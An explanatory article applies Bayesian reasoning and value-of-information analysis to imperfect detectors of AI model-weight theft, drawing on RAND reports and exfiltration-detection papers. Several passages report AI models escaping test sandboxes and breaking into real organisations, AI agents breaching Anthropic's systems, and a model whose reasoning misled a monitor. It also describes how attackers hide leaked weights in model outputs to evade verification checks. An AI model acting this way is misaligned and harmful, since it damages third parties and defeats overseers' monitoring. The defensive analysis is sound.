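# When Inconclusive Detection of AI Weight Theft Is Worth Its Cost

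## Stolen weights and why detection leaves doubt

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model uses to turn a user's text into an answer. During training, a computer adjusts billions of them until the model produces useful output. Anyone who copies the weights can therefore run the model without its developer. Developers can pay for monitoring that looks for signs of copying, but it seldom establishes whether copying took place. A developer deciding how much to spend on monitoring therefore has to work out what an uncertain result is worth.

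### What a copy gives its holder

Leading AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. Both models are now old, but the gap between training and running costs attracts thieves, who pay only to run the model they steal.

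The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, called such requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights, in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). That is probably truer for a state than for a hobbyist, since a model that fills terabytes of storage takes a lot of hardware to run. Still, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", and contrasts it with a stolen research idea, which is useless to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to act on it.

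A copy of the weights also lets someone use the model without its developer's supervision. Developers monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse some requests. Nevo points out that developers can't monitor a model that someone else runs on their own machines, and that anyone with the weights can remove the trained refusals with a little further training.

Weight theft cannot be reversed. Copying the file leaves the original in place, and the developer's own model works as well as before. The developer cannot cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen password, and whoever holds them can make more copies or pass them on. An alarm during the transfer may let the developer cut it off, but once the transfer is complete, anyone can only respond to the consequences.

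Those consequences may fade as newer models overtake the stolen one. Rodriguez raised this with Nevo, who thought it depended on what the thief wanted. In a contest between countries, the value of a stolen model declines, although the theft might still bring years of advantage. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere doesn't make the stolen one any safer.

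### Theft, unauthorised use and distillation

Security specialists use "exfiltration" to mean moving some or all of a model's weights out of the developer's control. News coverage often confuses it with two other things.

Querying a model through a stolen or forbidden account is unauthorised use. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can end the person's access by closing the account.

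Distillation means capturing one model's outputs and training a different model on them (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The distiller pays for the training and gets a model that imitates the original but has new weights. Distillation has ordinary uses in research. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI object to companies that gather the outputs in breach of American developers' terms of use.

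Usage is not settled on whether distillation counts as theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, on Chinese companies' "theft via distillation", and RAND includes distillation among the attacks it catalogues because its study covers mimicry of weights as well as copying. But the difference between distilling a model and copying its weights matters a great deal for detection. A distiller has to keep sending queries through the developer's service, where the developer can count them and shut them off, while someone who holds the weights never needs to send another query. Distillation could also explain why a rival's model starts to resemble the developer's, even if no file was stolen.

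### What defenders can see

Network traffic is the obvious place to look for stolen weights. RAND puts frontier models (the most capable of their day) in the terabytes, and a terabyte holds roughly as much plain text as a million books, so a copy in transit should stand out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the defender two advantages: this size, and the fact that a model's operations and outputs are largely predictable. The attacker's advantage is the large number of calls that users make to a popular model every day, all of which produce legitimate outgoing traffic. Developers also move weights around for legitimate reasons. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection, from training to machines that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, and a copy travelling between two of them can look much like a copy being stolen. A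 large transfer may therefore be a routine backup, and weights may still have been stolen when no unusual traffic appears, because they may have left from somewhere nobody was monitoring.

Access logs record which account opened the weight files, and when. An entry can look suspicious because an engineer started a new project at an odd hour, and it can look ordinary even though an employee stole files they were allowed to open, or an intruder used that employee's account. To illustrate how much a company has to trust its staff, Nevo supposes that it gives 50 people full read access and is 98% sure that each of them would not steal the weights. If the 50 cases are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The 98% is an assumption, and real colleagues are not independent of one another, but a log that shows only authorised names should still give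 the company little comfort.

Colleagues sometimes notice what software cannot, such as a workmate who keeps asking for access they don't need. But the workmate may just be curious, or the person reporting them may hold a grudge. People who like a thief, or who work remotely and rarely see one, report nothing. A report can also be right about the person and still leave doubt about whether the weights were stolen. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an engineer faces charges of hiding a recorder to capture talk about OpenAI's technology. If proved, that would be spying, but it would not be evidence that anyone copied a model.

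Replies from the developer's own servers that differ from what the model should have produced may be a sign of tampering. However, large computing systems do not repeat their calculations exactly from one chip to the next, so small deviations occur in honest traffic too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an adversary who controls the server running the model, and sets aside other routes such as a developer's laptop or the physical theft of the device. A clean result from this kind of check is therefore reassuring only about the server route.

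The other place to look is the outside world, where an unfamiliar model may behave like the developer's model and even make the same mistakes. It may be a copy, but it may also have been distilled from the original or trained on web pages that quote the original's output. If a thief retrains the copy or runs it only in private, outsiders have nothing to compare.

The final kind of evidence is intelligence about the thief, such as an informant's report, an intercepted message or an offer to sell the weights. It can be false, because sellers lie about their goods and hackers boast. A rival's sudden improvement is even weaker evidence, since good research would also produce it. Hearing nothing means little if the thief is a competent state. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

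Time does not always resolve doubt about what was stolen. The SolarWinds intrusion began in 2019, and investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers singled out more than 200 organisations as valuable targets, including Microsoft and the security firm FireEye. According to Nevo, they had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Outsiders later learned which networks the attackers had entered and that they had taken a great deal of information, but never learned its full content. A developer in that position would know about the break-in but not whether the attackers had taken the weights.

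The 2026 incidents had similar gaps. Anthropic's monitoring flagged only "some" of the start-up Cathedral's activity in Anthropic's business systems before Cathedral reported it, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced an attack days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

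### Who is attacking

How much of this a defender sees depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. OC1 is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access. OC4 is a hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state backing. The most capable nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 is a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public.

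### Two error rates

Two numbers describe how a detector performs. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm, given that a theft happened. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm, given that no theft happened. In symbols:

detection rate = P(alarm | theft)

false-alarm rate = P(alarm | no theft)

A monitoring system is an inconclusive detector if its alarm does not prove theft and its silence does not rule it out, which means its false-alarm rate is above zero and its detection rate is below 100%. If the two rates are equal, the alarm is as likely to sound without a theft as with one, so the developer learns nothing from it. The further apart the rates are, the more the developer can learn from whether the alarm sounds. Developers can usually raise the detection rate by sounding the alarm on fainter signs, but this also raises the false-alarm rate.

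In an invented example, a detector has a 40% detection rate over a year, so in 100 years that each contained a theft, its alarm would sound in about 40 and stay silent in about 60. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so the alarm would also sound in about 5 of 100 years without a theft. Before looking at the detector, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft in that year.

In these figures, "no theft" includes years in which intruders got in but took no weights. An alarm about such an intrusion therefore counts as false, even though the security team would want it. The detection rate also needs a deadline. For example, a theft discovered after 14 months counts as a miss if the rate is measured over one year.

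A single detection rate is also an average over attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all successful thefts come from OC3 groups and half from OC5, and that the detector catches 70% of the OC3 thefts and 10% of the OC5 thefts. The overall rate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, the same as in the example. A developer worried mainly about foreign intelligence services would greatly overestimate the detector by relying on that 40%, because it misses nine in ten thefts by those attackers.

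Past cases are little help in estimating the numbers. A search of the news on 6 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Anthropic said that nobody had reached its weights in the Cathedral intrusion, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The closest known cases are two leaks. RAND found in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irretrievably; the study cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks became public knowledge without a detector, but an intelligence service would presumably keep its copy secret.

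The short record of known thefts could mean that thefts are rare, or that victims have not noticed them or have kept quiet. RAND leans towards caution because most advanced intrusions go on for years before discovery. It warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced ones happen.

Monitoring takes money and staff time every year and will occasionally raise a false alarm. The example detector, whose figures are invented, misses more thefts than it catches. Monitoring will not settle whether a theft occurred, and a slightly better-informed guess is not worth buying for its own sake. Monitoring is worth buying only if it leads someone to act differently after an alarm, or after a year without one.

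## How an alarm or its absence changes the probability of theft

The example detector has an invented detection rate of 40% and false-alarm rate of 5%, and the chance of theft in a year is assumed to be 10%. If the alarm sounds, the probability of theft is a little under one half. Many people would conclude that theft was almost certain, because the alarm sounds so rarely in a year without one.

In 1,000 such years, thieves take the weights in 100, and the alarm sounds in 40 of those. In the other 900 years nobody takes the weights, but the alarm still sounds in 45. The alarm therefore sounds in 85 years, 40 of which include a theft, so the probability of theft in a year with an alarm is 40/85, or about 47%. The alarm stays silent in the remaining 915 years, 60 of which include a theft, so the probability of theft in a year without an alarm is 60/915, or about 6.6%.

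### Bayes' rule in odds form

The 10% is the prior, the probability of theft before anyone knows the detector's result. The 47% and 6.6% are posteriors, the probabilities after the result is known. Bayes' rule converts prior odds to posterior odds with a single multiplication. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9.

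posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if a theft happened than if it did not. For the example detector:

likelihood ratio of an alarm = 40% / 5% = 8

likelihood ratio of silence = (100% − 40%) / (100% − 5%) = 60% / 95% ≈ 0.63

If the probability of theft starts at 10% (odds of 1/9), an alarm raises it to about 47% (odds of 8/9), and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 6.6% (odds of about 0.07). A result with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

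An alarm raises the probability of theft by 37 percentage points, while silence lowers it by only about three. The changes differ in size because alarms are rare. At the start of the year, the developer expects an alarm with a probability of 8.5% and silence with a probability of 91.5%, and the two posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, must average to the original 10%. The developer therefore ends most years slightly less worried about theft, and about one year in twelve much more worried.

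The same detector gives very different posteriors for different priors:

| Prior | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 20% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 77% | 21% |

A single posterior probability of theft can also obscure which kind of thief is more likely. In the earlier example with invented rates, the detector raises an alarm for 70% of thefts by OC3 groups and 10% of thefts by OC5 states, and the two kinds of theft are equally common. Of the 85 years with an alarm, 35 contain an OC3 theft and 5 contain an OC5 theft. An alarm raises the probability of an OC5 theft from 5% to 5.9%, and silence lowers it to 4.9%. A developer who worries mainly about foreign intelligence services would learn almost nothing from this detector, even though its overall likelihood ratio is 8.

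### Rare events and false alarms

People tend to overlook the prior probability when they interpret an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces this mistake with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

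Axelsson applies the same reasoning to a small computer network. He assumes a million log entries and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten entries, so two entries in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If the detector raises a false alarm on one harmless entry in 100,000 and misses nothing, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector misses nothing.

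The absence of an alarm raises the probability that an entry is innocent only slightly. That probability is very close to 100% when no alarm sounds, but it was already very close to 100% before anyone installed the detector. It would be almost as high with a broken detector that never sounds.

Axelsson chose his figures for illustration, and two intrusions a day is far more than anyone would expect for weight theft. But his calculation shows why the unit of a false-alarm rate matters. The example detector's 5% covers a whole year, whereas engineers often count false alarms per log entry or per message. To keep the yearly rate at 5%, a system that examines 100,000 events a day could raise a false alarm on only about one event in 700 million, assuming the events are independent. At one in 100,000, which Axelsson treats as a demanding standard, it would raise about one false alarm a day.

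He also worried that staff would stop trusting the detector, because studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills had led him to conclude that most people lose trust in a device well before half its alarms are false. In the example, 45 of every 85 alarms are false. But the detector sounds only about once in twelve years, so a security team could investigate every alarm thoroughly. Loss of trust is probably a greater danger with the small daily alerts that a tired analyst has to dismiss or pass on before anybody declares an alarm.

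### Several alarms at once

A developer will usually have more than one detector. Suppose one system watches network traffic, another watches access logs, each has a likelihood ratio of 8, and both alarms sound. Multiplying the odds of theft by 8 twice raises a 10% prior to 88%. This is correct only if the alarms are independent, meaning that once we know whether a theft happened, one alarm doesn't make the other more likely. But one innocent event can easily set off both. For example, an engineer who moves a model to a new data centre at night will cause unusual traffic and an unusual log entry.

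The second multiplication should instead use the second alarm's likelihood ratio *given that the first has sounded*. Suppose that, after a first alarm, the second sounds in 70% of the years with a theft and 35% of the years without one (these figures are also invented). Its ratio is then 2, and the posterior is 64%. If the second system only rereads the first one's data, its ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 47%.

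Evidence from silent detectors also overlaps. Two silent detectors would lower the 10% to about 4% if they were independent, but a thief who can avoid one can probably avoid the other. Anthropic found a related problem in 2026 when it studied a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had broken into real computers. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic ran new monitoring software on the record of the test and found that it would have missed the break-in because it accepted the model's reasoning. Anyone reassured by both the model's reasoning and the monitor's silence would have counted the same evidence twice.

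### What researchers have measured

Few error rates have been measured for weight-theft detectors, and the best measurements cover a single route, in which a compromised server hides pieces of the weights in the wording of the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a check for this. A model chooses each token partly at random, so the developer records the random numbers used for each reply. A separate, trusted server then recalculates a random sample of replies using the same numbers. It should produce almost exactly the same tokens, so a mismatch is a reason for suspicion. The sample can be small. If 1% of replies carried hidden data, checking 460 replies would give a 99% chance of including at least one that did.

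The researchers estimated the most data an attacker could send without failing the check. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, the limit was below 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The extra time may help a developer respond. But applying Bayes' rule requires the probability that the alarm sounds, and the estimate only measures how much data can leave without an alarm.

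The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its introduction gives 10⁻² per cent (0.01%). The abstract has probably lost a percentage sign, because the paper's charts plot the rate in per cent. Both rates are per token. If tokens were independent, an innocent reply of 500 tokens would contain at least one false flag about 5% of the time at the lower rate and more than 99% of the time at the higher one. Somebody therefore has to decide how many flags, over what period, amount to an alarm. The researchers left that decision to the developer and described the flags as "probabilistic indicators rather than definitive evidence of compromise".

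*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) provides such a rule. The system judges each reply as a whole, so that several mismatches in one reply are not counted as independent evidence. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, can rise after a reply with a suspicious mismatch, and can shrink after a reply without one. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. On innocent traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only games that are fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 dollars. The researchers allow another 0.5% for mistakes in measuring the server's normal behaviour, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitoring runs.

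They tested the rule on four openly available models and two kinds of attacker. The better informed attacker knows the random numbers behind the check, and the less informed one does not. For each setting the researchers built 1,000 streams of 250 replies by resampling one set of recorded replies. The less informed attacker set off the alarm in every stream, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and no innocent stream set it off. Results for the better informed attacker depended on the model and on how fast the attacker leaked data:

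| Model | Slowest leak | Middle rate | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of streams in which the alarm sounded. With a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at least 100. It would raise a 10% prior to at least 92%, and silence would almost rule out a leak of that kind. For Qwen3-30B-A3B and the better informed attacker, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. But when the detector is silent, the developer doesn't know which attacker it faces, if any.

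All the streams in a setting reuse the same 250 replies, so 1,000 innocent streams without an alarm are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be. The 1% limit also assumes that the developer measured normal behaviour on an uncompromised server and that the traffic, hardware and software have not changed since. A developer that changes its software and remeasures normal behaviour every month starts a new 1% limit each time, so the limit for the year could approach 12%.

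The test also leaves out every other way of stealing weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one theft in ten uses this route and the detector catches all of those. It would then detect only 10% of all thefts. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm would raise the 10% prior probability of theft to 53%, but silence would lower it only to 9.2%.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their rule with a simpler one, based on the token categories in the earlier paper, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. The simpler rule raised an alarm on 98.4% of innocent streams for Llama-3.2-3B and on every innocent stream for the other three models. Against the better informed attacker, it raised an alarm on between 63% and 100% of streams. An alarm that occurs almost regardless of whether there was an attack gives almost no information. In the worst case,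 the rule raised an alarm on 63.1% of attacked streams and 98.4% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.64, so an alarm would be mild evidence that nobody had attacked. The simpler rule never raised an alarm against the less informed attacker.

The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, which never proposed sounding an alarm at the first bad token. But it does show how quickly small error rates add up. The innocent streams had 50,000 tokens or more, so even an error rate of 0.01% per token would produce about five false flags in each.

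### Silence and statements of "no evidence"

When a company announces that it has found no evidence of theft, how much this lowers the probability of theft depends on how likely its search was to detect one. For example, assume that the prior probability of theft is 10% and that the search never reports a theft that did not happen. If the search would detect 90% of thefts, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would detect only 30%, the probability falls to about 7%. The company's announcement may be worded identically in both cases.

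In April 2026 a small group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group guessed the web address on the day Anthropic announced the model, apparently with some help from a contractor's employee. The reports do not suggest that the group copied any weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or reached beyond the contractor's environment.

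By then the group had been using the model for two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg broke the story. Whatever monitoring covered the contractor's environment had not ended the access, so two weeks without an alarm there were very weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Anthropic's statement about its core systems may still be right, since different monitoring presumably covers those. But Anthropic made the statement while still investigating, so its search had had less time to find anything.

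David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. If a random Discord group could get in, he told Quiroz-Gutierrez, then China had already breached the model. The strength of this inference depends on how much more likely the group's success would be if China had stolen the weights than if it had not. Lax access controls would make both the group's success and a Chinese theft more likely, so the success is some evidence of theft. However, guessing a web address lets a person use a model without bringing them closer to its weights, and a state agency could steal weights from a company that kept every hobbyist out. For weight theft in particular, the likelihood ratio is therefore probably not far above 1.

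In October, after AI agents from the start-up Cathedral entered its business systems, Anthropic stated that the agents had not accessed its weights, a stronger claim than having no evidence that they did. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the agents came in through third-party software. They reached meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, according to AiSeek, and Anthropic closed the access on the same day that Cathedral reported it. There is some reason to believe Anthropic's claim, because Cathedral came forward and Anthropic could compare Cathedral's account with its own logs. A foreign intelligence service would offer no such account. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged only some of Cathedral's activity, so the absence of an alarm would be less reassuring if the intruder were more careful.

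Anthropic's tests of its own models' hacking skills give better evidence of how much the absence of an alarm should reassure us. No weights were stolen, but the tests show how easily organisations overlook an intrusion. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models reached the internet during exercises that should have been sealed and broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using, had noticed that the exercises had internet access. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

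Three months had passed without an alarm only because nobody was searching the records, which had contained the evidence all along. Once Anthropic started looking, it identified all three incidents within a day.

In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed in a second pass. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

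Axelsson's point about rare events applies especially strongly here. The first pass flagged about 1.9% of the transcripts, so if it caught every incident, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 52, far better than the example detector's 8. But the four incidents came from only seven runs, fewer than one run for every million flagged transcripts.

The empty result of the larger scan is still stronger evidence than the earlier silence, because the scan was tested on four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and found them all. The test was small, though. A scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and known incidents are probably easier to spot than undiscovered ones. Press coverage adds little, because *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts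 to find four models* rely mainly on Anthropic's own posts. METR's investigation, to which Anthropic has agreed, should be more independent.

Some people have also been reassured by the absence of a copy. The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Harris said an insider had told him about a conversation with a security official at an AI company. The official was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's work had appeared in China. The account is third-hand, and the official and company are unnamed, but the argument is natural and deserves an answer.

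Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, objected that the official's argument depends on thieves showing off what they stole. This is a good objection. Suppose that a state which stole a model would release something recognisable in one case out of ten, and that no lookalike would appear without a theft. The absence of a lookalike then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and it lowers a 10% prior to 9.1%. The argument would be strong only if thieves nearly always released something recognisable. Edouard Harris also said that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis", but the article offers no evidence for that, and an uninformative absence of lookalikes does not make theft more probable.

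### Where the prior comes from

All these calculations start from a prior probability of theft, which has to be estimated. The historical record contains no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that five developers have each operated for four years and that any theft would have had a 20% chance of becoming public. If the true risk were 1% a year for each developer, the chance of no publicly confirmed theft would be 96%. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance would still be 67%, so the clean record favours the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.4. The record counts more heavily against a risk of 50% a year, under which the chance would be about 12%.

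An analogy with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, can fill part of the gap. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimates how many employees of a leading American AI company might be leaking secrets to a foreign power. He starts from about 0.5%, which he describes as roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the project's thousand most important people. In a company where 1,000 employees have privileged access, that would mean five people. His estimate concerns research secrets, which a person can memorise, so applying it to weight theft would require a further guess about how many of the five could copy terabytes of weights.

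The remaining option is to ask people who work on the problem. Dean wrote his forecast to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027. He published the results of polls taken at security workshops. At one in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state "will most likely" take the weights of a leading model from an American company by the end of 2029. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

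The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement; the poll did not ask them for a probability. Someone who agrees that an event is "most likely" presumably puts it above 50%, and could mean 55% or 95%. If the risk is constant, a 50% chance over the five years is about 13% a year for all US developers together. If five developers shared the risk equally, each would face just under 3% a year. If thieves targeted only one developer, it would face the whole 13%. The example detector's 10% lies within this range, but so does 3%. The statement covers only thieves who work for a state, and others, such as criminals, would add to the risk.

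The poll deserves some weight, mainly because security professionals may know of incidents that never became public, but not much. The respondents were a small group who had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, where they were planning for such scenarios. They had probably read the same reports and talked to the same people, so 21 agreeing answers are much weaker evidence than 21 independent ones. The published wording also doesn't define theft, and the participants answered two years ago, when the models and the companies' defences were different.

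Dean also reports that ten participants polled in a January 2025 session gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole American weights in 2027. This guess at a detection rate happens to be close to the example detector's 40%. If the guess were right, the government told the developer what it knew, and it never raised a false alarm, a month without a warning would lower a 10% prior to about 5.6%.

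The prior has to exclude the evidence that the detector will supply. If a security chief raises the estimate from 3% to 10% because of odd network traffic, then multiplies the odds by 8 because the same traffic set off the alarm, they have counted that traffic twice. After the alarm, the probability of theft is 20% with a 3% prior and 47% with a 10% prior. The developer needs to settle which is right only if it would act differently at 47% than at 20%.

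## When a changed probability is worth paying for

A developer should act differently at 47% than at 20% only if some response is worth its cost at the higher probability but not at the lower one. Suppose the response is an emergency programme to limit what thieves can do with the weights. It costs $200 million and prevents $1,000 million of losses if thieves have the weights, but prevents none if nobody took them. Both sums are invented, like the example detector's error rates and the 10% prior.

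### The action threshold

Call the cost of the response K, the loss it averts B, and the probability of theft p. Responding averts an expected loss of p × B, so it is worthwhile if p × B is greater than K. Dividing by B gives the action threshold, the probability of theft above which the response is worth taking:

action threshold = K / B = $200 million / $1,000 million = 20%

The developer should hold back at the 10% prior and after a year without an alarm, when the probability is 6.6%, but it should respond after an alarm, when the probability is 47%. The 47% doesn't need to be exact, because the developer would make the same choice at 30% or 90%. With a 3% prior, the choice after an alarm would be harder, because the probability would rise to just under 20%, where responding and holding back are almost equally good.

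B is only the loss that the response programme can still prevent. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage and the programme could prevent a tenth of it, B is $1 billion. Nobody can undo the copying, so B may be much smaller than the total damage, and it probably shrinks with every week between the theft and the alarm. K should include delayed work and worried customers as well as the programme's direct cost.

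### The value of the example detector

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a signal instead of before, excluding the signal's cost. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a recent paper in decision analysis, traces two ways of measuring it to the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used the increase in expected utility, a number for how good an outcome is. Ronald Howard used the most a decision-maker should pay for the information.

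The two measures agree for someone who is risk neutral, who values a 10% chance of saving $1,000 million as much as saving $100 million for certain. In a risk-averse organisation, the measures can differ on which of two departments would gain more from its information. The calculations below assume risk neutrality and measure everything in dollars.

The developer has two possible actions, and there are two possible states of the world. If holding back counts as zero in both states, the invented figures give these results:

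| | Theft | No theft |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | +$800 million | −$200 million |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The $800 million is the $1,000 million loss averted by responding, minus the $200 million cost of the response. Not responding to a theft is still a disaster, but the table measures only the difference a response would make.

Without a detector, responding has an expected result of 10% × $800 million − 90% × $200 million, which is a loss of $100 million. The developer therefore does not respond, which has an expected result of zero.

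With the detector, the developer can limit its response to years with an alarm. A theft and an alarm occur together in 4% of years (10% × 40%), and responding then gains $800 million, which adds $32 million to the yearly average. A false alarm occurs in 4.5% of years (90% × 5%), and responding then wastes $200 million, which subtracts $9 million. The detector is worth the difference, $23 million a year.

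If d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the calculation is:

value = p × d × (B − K) − (1 − p) × f × K

This version applies when the developer would hold back without the detector and would respond only to an alarm. A longer formula covers every case:

value = max(0, P(alarm and theft) × B − P(alarm) × K) + max(0, P(silence and theft) × B − P(silence) × K) − max(0, p × B − K)

Each "max" stands for the developer's choice between responding and holding back, which yields zero. The developer chooses after either an alarm or silence, and the formula subtracts what the developer would have got by choosing without the detector.

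The developer's gain of $23 million a year is an average. Over 1,000 years, it would gain $800 million in 40 of them and lose $200 million in 45, and the detector would make no difference in the other 915. Most of the alarms the developer paid to answer would be false, but its total gains would still far exceed its losses.

If the signal always revealed whether a theft had happened, the developer would respond in the 10% of years with a theft and never waste the $200 million. The value of perfect information is therefore 10% × $800 million, or $80 million a year, and no detector can be worth more than that for this decision. A developer that wanted monitoring only for this purpose could reject a detector that cost $100 million a year without checking its error rates.

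### When the loss is too small or too large

The $1,000 million is the hardest of these figures to estimate, so we vary it to see how the detector's value changes, keeping the cost of the response at $200 million and the prior at 10%. All the figures are invented or follow from invented ones.

| Loss averted (B) | Action threshold | Value of the detector | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
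| $300 million | 67% | 0 | $10 million |
| $425 million | 47% | 0 | $22.5 million |
| $1,000 million | 20% | $23 million | $80 million |
| $2,000 million | 10% | $63 million | $180 million |
| $2,500 million | 8% | $33 million | $180 million |
| $3,050 million | 6.6% | 0 | $180 million |
| $5,000 million | 4% | 0 | $180 million |

If B is below about $425 million, the action threshold is above 47%, and the developer should never respond, even after an alarm. If B is above about $3,050 million, the threshold is below 6.6%, and the developer should always respond, even without an alarm. For losses this small or this large, the detector's result doesn't change what the developer should do, so the detector is worth nothing.

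A developer that counts only its own lost sales might put B at $300 million, while a government that counts harm to the public might put it at $5,000 million. They would make opposite decisions about whether to respond, but neither should pay anything for the detector.

The detector is worth most when B is $2,000 million. The action threshold then equals the 10% prior, so without a detector, acting and not acting are equally good choices for the developer. The detector is then worth 35% as much as perfect information. This percentage is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, and the same formula holds for any detector when the prior equals the threshold.

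At $2,500 million, the detector is valuable only when it raises no alarm. The developer would already respond at the 10% prior, which is above the 8% threshold, so an alarm raises the probability by 37 percentage points without changing the decision. Silence lowers the probability by about three points, to 6.6%, which lets the developer skip the programme. This is worth $33 million a year, after allowing for the thefts that occur in some silent years.

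### When the prior is too low or too high

With B back at $1,000 million, the detector is worth buying only if the prior probability of theft is between about 3% and 28%. Outside that range, the developer would make the same choice whether or not the alarm sounded. The 20% action threshold is odds of 1 to 4. An alarm multiplies the prior odds by 8, so it raises them to the threshold only if they are at least 1 to 32, a prior of about 3%. Silence multiplies the odds by about 0.63, so it brings the probability below the threshold only if the prior is under about 28%.

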